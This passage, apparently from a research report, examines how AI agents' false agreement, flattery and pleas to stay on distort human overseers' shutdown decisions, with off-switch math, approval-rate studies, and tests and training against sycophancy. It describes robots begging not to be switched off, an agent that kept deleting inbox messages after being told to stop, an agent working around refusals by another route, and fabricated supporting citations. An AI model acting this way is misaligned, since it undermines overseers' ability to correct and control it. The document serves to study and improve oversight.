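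Knowing that the assistant sometimes yields doesn't help the person recover what she has lost. Suppose she knows it yields half the time. Her opening view is right half the time, and the assistant is twice as likely to say "Agreed" when she is right as when she is wrong, so after hearing it she should be 67% sure of her view. In both versions, her opening view is still her best choice, so she does what she would have done anyway. The same holds for every value of *q*. She can discount the assistant's agreement, but she can't infer from it the objection the assistant didn't make.

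### Needless shutdown and wrongful continuation

An overseer can err by stopping an agent that should have continued (a needless shutdown) or by letting one continue that should have stopped (a wrongful continuation). Both errors occur in the game when the assistant yields. On version 1.0, the person switches the assistant off and misses a gain of 3, and on version 2.0, she runs code that doesn't work.

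A small change in what the assistant says can replace a missed opportunity with a crash. Suppose the assistant with modern code tells the person which code it has and recommends running it, although it estimates that not running it would be just as good. A person who yields then loses 5 on version 1.0 from a crash, instead of 5 on version 2.0 from a missed opportunity. The average loss is still 1.5*r*, but all of it now comes from running code that should not have run.

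The game adds up gains and losses as if they were interchangeable, but an overseer often faces very unequal ones. Let *p* be the probability that shutdown is warranted, *s* the cost of a needless shutdown and *w* the cost of a wrongful continuation. Continuing has an expected cost of *pw* and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*s*, so she should stop the agent if

$$p>\frac{s}{s+w}.$$

Suppose stopping the file-clearing agent needlessly does 1 unit of harm, from a day's delay, and letting it destroy the only copies of some records does 9 units. An overseer should then stop the agent if she thinks the chance that shutdown is warranted is above 10%. If she starts at 30%, she should stop it unless the conversation brings her below 10%. If the agent agrees with her, she stops it, as she would have done anyway, so only an objection could change her decision.

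Suppose an agent agrees with her 90% of the time when shutdown is warranted and 10% of the time when it isn't. If it objects, her estimate that shutdown is warranted falls to about 5% and she lets it continue. Her expected loss over both outcomes is 0.34, compared with 0.70 if she stops the agent without asking. If the agent always agrees, her expected loss stays at 0.70. If it agrees 60% of the time when it should object, her expected loss is still 0.69, so nearly all the benefit of the conversation is gone well before the agent always agrees.

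This overseer's expected cost is higher if she is the one who gives way. Suppose a fluent reply with no evidential value persuades her that the folder is safe, and she lets the agent continue. The chance that shutdown was warranted is still 30%, so her expected cost is 2.7, almost four times what it would have been if she had stopped the agent without asking.

The relative costs are reversed if the agent is closing a security hole. If a needless shutdown costs 9 and a wrongful continuation costs 1, the threshold for shutdown is 90%. Even the discerning agent's agreement raises the overseer's estimate only to 79%, so she should let it finish. If she stops it because it agreed, her expected cost is 1.9, compared with 0.8 for continuing. With an agent that always agrees, the expected costs are 6.3 for stopping and 0.3 for continuing.

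An agent that sides with the overseer can cause a needless shutdown if she is worried, or continue when it should stop if she is impatient. An overseer who sides with the agent is more likely to let it continue wrongly, because an agent in the middle of a task will usually argue for finishing it. That error is also more likely to be discovered, since auditors will eventually ask for the missing records. A needless shutdown may leave nothing to discover, so a company that learns only from incidents will probably undercount its needless shutdowns.

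### The incentive to ask

False agreement can also remove an AI system's reason to consult anyone. In the off-switch game, let *U* be the value of the proposed action to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and let π(*U*) be the probability that she approves an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to defer as

$$\Delta=E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max(E[U],\,0).$$

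The first term is the robot's expected value from waiting, since it gets *U* if she approves the action and zero if she refuses. The second is the highest expected value it could get on its own, by either acting at once or switching itself off.

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person approves only good actions, waiting is worth 8, so the incentive to defer is 4. If she stops only half of the harmful ones, waiting is worth 6 and the incentive falls to 2. If she approves whatever the robot recommends, π(*U*) is always 1 and waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. The incentive is zero, and if asking takes any time, the robot does better not to ask, like the warehouse robot described earlier.

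This holds for any action the robot expects to be useful. When approval is automatic, the first term is *E*[*U*], which equals the second term when *E*[*U*] is positive. The robot also has no reason to ask about an action with a negative expected value, because it would switch itself off instead of proposing it.

Refusing good actions lowers the incentive further. If the person stops a share *d* of harmful actions and wrongly refuses a share *e* of good ones, the incentive in this example is 4*d* − 8*e*, which is negative when *e* is more than half of *d*.

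Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a version for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her answer doesn't depend on the action's value, the first term is zero and asking can't help. Any overruling then does harm on average, just as pressing the switch at random would.

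Both kinds of false agreement make an overseer's approval depend less on whether the action is good. An agent that talks her out of a sound objection makes her more likely to approve a bad action. An agent that drops its own warning because she seems impatient leaves her to decide without a fact that would have changed her answer.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who first tells a robot which options she prefers, such as one risotto recipe over another. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons. As in the original off-switch game, it has reason to leave the off switch alone only while it is unsure of her tastes. People in this model sometimes pick the worse of two similar options by mistake, but they have no incentive to lie. An overseer who claims to agree because she is tired of arguing misleads the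 agent more than these mistakes do. If the agent believes her, it becomes surer of what she wants and has less reason to ask next time.

There is little reason to think that current agents calculate anything like Δ. But their developers decide how often an agent should ask, and at least one developer has concluded that asking was no longer doing much good.

### How readily people approve

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users who have to approve each command develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most subscription plans an automatic classifier would review each command in place of the user. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts.

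Most commands are safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

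Together, the two figures give a rough measure of how strongly an approval indicates that a command is safe. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.1, while a refusal multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by about 4.5. In the robot example above, if a person stopped 13.6% of harmful actions, the robot's incentive to defer would be 0.54 out of a possible 4. That incentive would disappear if she also refused 7% of the good actions.

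Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They also weren't working on their own code, and people may look harder when their own files are at risk.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found more resistance. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately approved 96 of 238 of these overreaching actions, or 40%. An automatic reviewer approved about 46%, so people did at least as well. They had little time to tire over 18 prompts, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. It is also less clear that every approval was a mistake, since a person may welcome something she didn't request.

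A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they mostly said yes, so planning to decide later gave them no extra protection. About 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead (148 actions), 133 of them after a person approved.

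Other evidence suggests that many approvals express no opinion about the action. When *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 users of AI agents for an experiment, 13 used "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A developer who took repeated approvals as proof that an agent's judgment was sound would make the same mistake as an overseer who takes the AI's "Agreed" as proof that her own judgment is sound.

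People are much more critical of some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual commands. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a different feature, but it does show that she read the plan. A conversation about shutdown is probably closer to reviewing a plan, since an overseer who raises it is already worried. But the conversation may never start if the request that should have worried her was the fifty-first prompt of the afternoon and she approved it without much thought.

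### Robots that ask to stay on

An agent might also object to the shutdown itself. The best-known experiment on this used a small humanoid robot called Nao. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with the robot planning a week's activities and playing a question game. The robot was chatty and told jokes with half of them, and kept to the task with the rest. An experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies.

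At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared that it would "not brighten up again". Thirteen of these 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea.

The researchers asked all 14 why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three pointed out that the choice was theirs, two hoped to continue the interaction, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's behavior.

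A chatty manner had no clear effect on whether people switched the robot off, but it unexpectedly made them hesitate less when the robot pleaded to stay on. Those who switched it off despite the plea took about 14 seconds if it had been businesslike and 6 if it had been chatty. People who heard no plea took 4 or 5 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that an emotional outburst is harder to make sense of when it comes from a machine that has shown no emotion before. If so, an overseer shouldn't assume that her agent's dry manner would make a plea easy to dismiss.

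People who left the robot on because it begged were yielding without evidence, since the robot followed a script and would have begged whether or not there was a good reason to leave it on. This was not quite false agreement, because nobody had to believe anything about a disputed fact. The stakes were also very low, and the experimenter had only offered a choice.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, explicitly told 106 students in advance to turn a Nao robot off after finishing a task with it. When the students reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five didn't turn it off, though some may only have told the experimenter that they were unsure what to do. Every student heard the plea, so there is no comparison group, but the share is close to that in the earlier experiment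 even though obeying the robot now meant disobeying a person.

Some of the students had supervised the robot, some had worked with it as an equal, and some had only talked to it. Supervisors were no more likely than the others to turn it off, but they refused its request faster and took longer to grant it. Formal authority over an agent may therefore make an overseer more comfortable refusing its requests without making her refuse more often.

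People can react to a shutdown even when the machine doesn't object. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students switch off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to watch them sort screws. When its motors all cut out at once, as they normally would, most students described the robot as having died. When it first folded itself up slowly, most described it as going to sleep. The researchers told every student to switch the arm off, so the experiment can't show whether people would be reluctant to switch off a robot if they saw that as its death.

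These robots recited fixed lines, and no experiment seems to have tested a language model that makes its own case for staying on. The closest parallel is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes more. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), all six manipulative replies tested kept people chatting longer than an ordinary reply did. The replies included pleading, ignoring the goodbye and implying that the user needed permission to leave. Some people reported guilt, but others were angry or found the replies creepy, so they may have stayed to protest rather than because the chatbot had won them over. Leaving a chat is also an easier decision than a shutdown because it does nothing to the chatbot.

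### Obeying without agreeing

Two developers have written rules that bear on whether a model must stop when an overseer tells it to. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally puts safety first when a model's aims conflict. It defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which *THE Journal* described in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

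A model could follow both rules and still tell the overseer that the shutdown is a mistake. Anthropic's reason implies that this will sometimes happen, because a model with flawed values or a mistaken belief may sincerely disagree with a correct order. If the model would stop only once the overseer had convinced it, the rule would fail in the cases Anthropic wrote it for.

Separating obedience from agreement also makes honesty easier. An agent that has to stop regardless gains nothing by pretending to agree, and its overseer keeps control even when it openly disagrees. If she makes a mistake, a reviewer can find the objection in the transcript. However, the experiments with robots suggest that an objection can work as pressure. The overseer can check a claim like "Every file in this folder has a copy on the backup server," but "please let me finish" gives her nothing to check.

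Outward obedience can also conceal disagreement. *Let the Agent Do It?* quotes a practitioner who refused several of an agent's requests and then watched it pursue the task by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Each refusal stopped a particular action, but the practitioner may have objected to the whole aim, and the agent may have registered only an objection to the method. If the agent says "understood" after such a refusal, it has obeyed an order without the two of them agreeing on what the order was. Microsoft's requirement to fail the task instead of working around the rules seems aimed at this problem.

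### Should a shutdown wait for agreement?

One could object that none of this should matter, because an overseer who wants to shut an agent down should just do it. Yan recounts a case that supports this view. A safety researcher had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. Nothing the agent could have said would have justified waiting to shut it down.

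The objection is right about authority. Requiring the agent's agreement for shutdown would give the agent a veto, and an agent with a bad goal or a false belief would be the most likely to use it. The requirement would also reward persuasiveness, and the experiments above show that even a scripted plea persuades some people. The overseer should be able to stop the agent before the conversation or at any point during it.

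But a person who can stop the agent may still not know whether she should. In the File Deletion Game, the person always has the off switch, and if she relies only on what she already knows, her payoff is 1. If the assistant first tells her whether its code is legacy or modern, she can make the right decision in all four cases, and her payoff is 2. The assistant doesn't have to recommend anything, and she doesn't have to ask whether it agrees with her decision. The whole improvement comes from the report, as Garber and colleagues' result on full reports would predict.

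However, the report has to be honest. Suppose the assistant always claims that its code suits her computer. If she believes the claim, she runs the code in all four cases and gets 0.5, which is less than she would get by ignoring it. If the assistant reports honestly with probability *h* and otherwise makes this claim, believing it is worth 0.5 + 1.5*h*. She could instead believe it only on version 2.0, where a false report loses her 1 instead of 5, and switch the assistant off whenever she has version 1.0. This policy is worth 1 + 0.25*h*, and it is better unless the assistant is honest more than 40% of the time. She can therefore get some use out of a fairly unreliable report if she relies on it only where a false one would do little harm.

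How long she should wait for a report depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do. The file-clearing agent can resume tomorrow, but a deleted record may be gone for good, so she can pause the job first and ask questions afterwards. Pausing an agent halfway through closing a security hole might leave the system more exposed than before the agent began. In that case she would do better to ask about the system's state before pressing the switch, as long as she could still press it if the agent didn't answer.

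## Tests and remedies

When an agent writes "You're right", it may have learned something or only given in. To tell which, an overseer has to compare the conversation with something outside it, such as what each side thought beforehand or what the agent says when it doesn't know her opinion.

Suppose an AI agent is installing a security patch on a company's 40 web servers and has finished 12. The overseer sees a rise in failed page requests and asks whether the agent should stop. The agent advises continuing, because the failures began before it patched the first server and the other 28 are still vulnerable to a known attack. She disagrees and says the patch seems to be causing the failures. The agent answers, "You're right, the patch is the likely cause. Stopping now is safer." She can apply five tests to this conversation before she acts on it.

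### Recording both views first

In the first test, the person and the agent must each write down how likely it is that the agent should stop, and why, before they discuss anything. Neither sees the other's entry. Say she wrote 60%, because the failures rose while the patch was going out, and the agent wrote 10%, because the failures began at 9:10 and it installed the first patch at 9:40. The entries show that the agent later moved to her side and that she didn't move at all.

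Recording the overseer's and the agent's estimates separately before they talk shows where each started. A transcript can show this too, but not if the agent adopts the overseer's view before stating its own. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had this problem in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, where pairs of models discussed trivia questions. They had to collect the first answers separately, because a model that saw its partner's answer generally adopted it, even if it would have answered differently alone. The record also helps the overseer, who may not remember an hour later that she started at 60%. A written estimate of 10% is harder to misread than the indirect disagreement that many readers missed in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

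The record shows who changed their view, but not whether they had good reason to. The recorded views may also be less independent than they look, since an agent that has read the overseer's earlier messages already knows what worries her, and even the question "Should we stop?" is a hint. Writing a view down can also make a model stick to it, as Kumaran and colleagues found when they let a model see its own earlier choice.

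### Asking the agent again

In the second test, the overseer gives the logs to a new copy of the agent and asks whether the patching should continue, without mentioning her own view. If she does this five times and all five copies advise continuing, something in the original conversation changed the agent's answer. Li and colleagues argue that agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, which requires a cue from the user, a shift towards the user and a worse answer as a result. The new copies' answers give her a baseline for measuring the shift, but they don't show whether the original agent's answer got worse.

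When the overseer puts the question to a fresh copy of the agent, she has to remove her opinion from the prompt and leave in every fact she contributed. If she had told the file-clearing agent about the court order and then left the order out of the fresh prompt, the agent's justified change of mind would look like capitulation. Five copies that read the same log will repeat its errors, so their agreement counts for little more than one answer. A colleague who hasn't seen the conversation can look at the same logs, since the overseer can't start afresh herself.

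In the third test, she repeats the dialogue with another copy but takes the opposite side, saying that the failures have nothing to do with the patch and that the agent should carry on. If this copy also tells her she is right, the agent's agreement depends on her opinion and not on the state of the servers. She should use a copy because arguing the wrong side with the live agent would leave a false claim in its context.

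Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics, each with two opposing stances. On seven of the topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with whichever side the user took, on average 93% of the time. On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the true stance about 96% of the time and with the false one less than 6% of the time.

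On settled facts, these rates give the model's agreement a likelihood ratio of at least 16. A model that agreed with each side of a factual question 93% of the time would have a ratio of 1.

Testing only one side of a question can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. Buchan's model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse about as often. Testing both sides also exposed a flaw in a steering method for reducing sycophancy. The method cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% but also cut agreement with true statements by 14%.

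However, the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Buchan's prompt had told the model to act as a friend having a casual conversation. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% with neutral wording, and to 2% when the prompt told the model to answer as an expert. An overseer who chats informally with her agent and then tests it with a formal prompt could easily conclude that it doesn't follow her opinion. A formal prompt could also mislead her when she questions the fresh copies in the second test. Both tests should therefore keep the tone and instructions of the real conversation, though a model that passes may still be consistently wrong.

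### Asking for evidence and keeping score

The fourth test requires whoever changed their mind to name a fact they didn't have when they gave their first view. It applies to both the person and the AI. If the overseer had given way instead, "the log shows failures at 9:10, and I've opened it" would pass, but "the AI seemed very sure" would not.

Suppose the agent offers what looks like new evidence, a bulletin from the patch's maker reporting failed requests on similar servers, but she looks for the bulletin and finds that it doesn't exist. She has to check because convincing support is easy to fabricate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used model-written rebuttals, with an invented author, paper title, journal and abstract, to argue for both right and wrong answers, so a tidy citation doesn't show whether the answer it supports is right.

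The test can also be too strict if she accepts only facts that came from the other side. An objection with no new facts may still lead the agent to recheck the log and find that it misread the time zone, which is new evidence she can confirm. But a true fact can still mislead her if the agent picked it to suit her view and left out the rest.

The fifth test is to compare past agreements and disagreements with how things turned out. Suppose the company has records of 60 decisions in which the overseer wanted to stop and the agent at first disagreed. The agent changed its mind in 40 of them, and the overseer was right in 30 of those, or 75%. It kept disagreeing in the other 20, and she was right in 15 of those, also 75%. The agent's change of mind therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it was no evidence that she was right. Scoring only the agreements would have hidden this, because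 75% sounds like a good reason to trust them.

This is the only one of the five tests that measures what the overseer most needs to know, and it is the hardest to carry out. Sixty cases give a rough estimate at best, and updating the model makes the old cases less relevant. Once a job is stopped, the overseer may also never learn whether stopping it was right. To find out in this example, the engineers would have had to try each suspect patch on a spare server afterwards.

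If all the tests came out this way, the overseer should give no weight to the agent's "You're right". But she should still consider its first answer, which claimed that the failures began half an hour before the first patch. She can check this in the log in a few seconds. If it is true, her 60% was too high.

### Training models to resist pressure

Developers can also try to train false agreement out of the model. A model that never changes its answer would pass any test that only counts caving, so each method should also be checked for whether the model still accepts valid corrections. Lee recommends that every sycophancy benchmark report correction rates alongside cave rates, but some of the best-known training results don't include both.

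Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, developed a method called Pressure-Tune. They built 11,190 short dialogues from school science questions. In each, the model gives the right answer and a user insists on a wrong one. A stronger model, given the right answer, then wrote a reasoned reply that rejects the user's suggestion and repeats the original answer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small open models to produce such replies.

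Training made the models much harder to mislead. The share of right answers that Qwen3-4B gave up when a user suggested a wrong one fell from 45% to 1%, while its accuracy before pressure stayed at 85%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 92% to 12%, but its accuracy dropped from 80% to 77%.

Zhang and colleagues say the trained models still respond to valid feedback, but the user in their pressure tests always suggests a wrong answer. Even when the model's first answer is wrong, the user suggests another wrong one. So the results can't distinguish a model that weighs objections from one that ignores them.

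Consistency training has a similar gap. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. This turns something much like the test with fresh copies into a training target. A second version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match. Neither version needs an answer key, because the target comes from the model itself.

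Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 68% of the time before training and about 80% after either version of the training, and it became slightly more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86% to 89% with the first version but lost about a point of accuracy. The researchers warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant remarks might learn to ignore too much. They didn't test whether it would still accept a user's correct suggestion.

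### Keeping the ability to accept corrections

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested this. They had two small models argue over trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn, producing a tree of conversations. Each reply scored points for every right answer in it and in the branches that followed. The researchers then trained models to prefer high-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and cases where it should give in. For comparison, they trained other copies only to hold firm.

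| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | Hold firm only | 65% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 53% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hold firm only | 51% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Training Mistral only to hold firm mostly replaced giving in too easily with resisting valid correction. The same training made the 70B model worse on both, and in some runs it stopped answering questions. Balanced training improved the 70B model on both, and the likelihood ratio of its changing its mind rose from about 1.4 to 3.5 if every lost answer counts as a switch.

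Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the choices an 8B model made after balanced training from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. Deciding this way works well for trivia, but it would work less well for a fact that only the overseer has, such as that morning's court order, because the model may have no reason to find it plausible.

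Later results are less encouraging. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on four sets of questions. They suggested an unsupported wrong answer after a model answered correctly, and provided a reference note containing real evidence after it answered incorrectly. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned on fact-checking questions by 33 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected when given the evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points, depending on how the researchers presented the note.

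Training the same model on both skills together worked better on those questions. The share of right answers it dropped fell by 26 points, and it accepted evidence slightly more often than before. But joint training failed to improve both skills in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues think this is because caving and correcting rely on many of the same internal components.

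Training can also backfire on a model that already resists pressure well. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave up the smallest share of its right answers, 17% on average, but training it to resist pressure raised that share on all four sets of questions. Similarly, when Irpan and colleagues tried ordinary preference training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate at which it avoided the user's wrong answer fell from 86% to 73%.

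Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to separate resisting pressure from responding to evidence by rewarding each on its own. For each question, they wrote two opposing sets of evidence and added claims of authority at three strengths. The model earned reward for answering as it would have without the pressure, and also for changing its answer when the evidence changed.

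Both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence improved after training. The researchers used another model to score how strongly two answers contradicted each other, from 0 to 1. For Mistral 7B on factual questions, the score between answers under weak and strong pressure fell from 0.049 to 0.032, while the score between answers to opposing evidence rose from 0.29 to 0.38. On a separate benchmark with kinds of pressure that weren't in the training, sycophancy fell by up to 17 points. But the evidence came with the question, so these results don't show whether the model would accept a correction after it had already answered.

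All of these studies trained small or superseded models, and an overseer can't retrain her agent anyway. She can ask its developer for both rates, and be wary if she gets only one. She can also present her evidence as a source rather than as her own opinion. Before any training, the models studied by Ma and colleagues corrected their wrong answers less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points, when the same note appeared as the user's opinion ("I think...") instead of as a reference note. If she has the lawyers' order, she should paste it in rather than paraphrase it.

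### Who speaks first

The order in which the parties speak may also matter. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired a strong model with a weak one and found that the team's accuracy fell by almost nine points when the strong one went first. Both models had answered separately before the discussion, but the one that went first was also the first to receive the other's argument, and the strong model often switched to the weak model's answer. Balanced training largely removed this effect.

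To test people, researchers usually compare a serial workflow, in which a person decides before seeing the AI system's advice, with a concurrent one, in which the advice is available from the start. In Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, doctors diagnosed 82 difficult hormone-related cases with help from a system called PULSE, which was right 57% of the time on its own. Five junior specialists worked serially, while three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) worked concurrently.

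Accuracy was similar in both workflows. The serial group got between 48% and 56% of cases right, and the concurrent group between 45% and 62%. Without help, junior specialists averaged 35% and residents 23%. In the serial group, the doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes after seeing PULSE's answer. Each of them gained more correct answers than they lost by changing their minds.

The serial doctors committed to a diagnosis first, yet their final diagnoses correlated more closely with PULSE's (0.72 to 0.88) than the concurrent group's did (0.29 to 0.75). Huang and colleagues suggest that advice has more influence when it arrives after a first diagnosis. The groups were very small and contained different people, so the difference may have other causes. Still, an overseer who writes down her view before reading the agent's answer should treat that first view as her independent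 opinion, not any later agreement with the agent.

Tool to Teammate, a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, compared the two orders more directly, with the AI system giving either the first opinion or the second. According to *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), both orders improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but doctors working with the system did not clearly outperform the system alone. Neither study gives an overseer much reason to expect that the order alone will protect her.

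Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept advice on it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced overreliance but took more effort. It doesn't always help enough. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students who talked to persuasive advisers had all committed to an answer first, and many still gave it up.

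### Showing people more

Showing an overseer how the agent reached its conclusion seems a natural way to help her. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were fairly priced or overpriced. Everyone saw the photographs, the technical details and an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the details. Some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

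| What people saw besides the overall verdict | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 56% | 1.2 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 1.1 | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 1.2 | 63.9% |
| Both | 77% | 65% | 1.2 | 66.9% |

People made more correct decisions with the fullest display, but only because they agreed with the system more often. They were no better at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio of their agreement barely changed. Copying the system's verdict every time would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. If the system had been less reliable than they were, the same display would have made their decisions worse.

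Showing people the system's two separate verdicts changed almost nothing when the verdicts conflicted. When they matched, showing them raised agreement with right advice from 71% to 80%, but it also cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. A match did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model.

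The participants were amateurs who judged cars for a fixed fee and never learned which of their decisions were right. An overseer with her own servers at stake might check more carefully. But she would see the same sort of match if her dashboard showed "continue" for both the agent's log check and its settings check. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, along with what a conflict implies about the system's reliability. They haven't tested this yet, and it would help only where conflicts predict errors.

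### When time or feedback is short

If pausing the agent does little harm, the overseer can pause it and take her time over the tests. That may not be possible with the security patch, since every minute of delay leaves 28 servers open to attack. She can still write down a number before she reads the agent's view, and ask it to do the same. Software could start the fresh and reversed copies automatically when she opens the conversation, so that their answers arrive while she is still talking. She can also briefly say how unsure she is, and ask what changed the agent's mind, as long as she asks for something she can check in time.

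The other measures have to be taken before an incident. Nobody can retrain a model or build up a record of outcomes during one, and cognitive forcing requires extra effort when the overseer has least to spare. Before deploying the agent, the company could run the reversed dialogue on dozens of past incidents, in the tone its overseers use, and tell them the agreement rates.

A person who never learns the outcomes of her decisions can't score past agreements, check conversation calibration, or learn from her mistakes as the students with feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The written record, the fresh copies, the reversed dialogue and the demand for evidence still work, because they don't depend on knowing the outcomes. They can show that someone gave way, but not who was right.

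Rehearsals can fill part of that gap. Engineers could break a test server with a bad patch, or introduce an unrelated fault while a good patch goes out, and then have overseers and agents discuss whether to stop. Since the engineers know whether the patch is to blame, they can measure how often each side gives way when it is right and when it is wrong. They could run hundreds of these conversations with copies of the agent and a simulated overseer, but perhaps only a dozen with each real overseer. A rehearsal may be easier than a real decision, and people or models that recognize it as a test may behave differently.

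If a decision is both urgent and too unusual to rehearse, the overseer can draw on her own estimate, whatever facts she can check in time, and how much worse one error would be than the other. In the patch example, the most useful step in the first minute is checking the log to see whether the failures began before 9:40.
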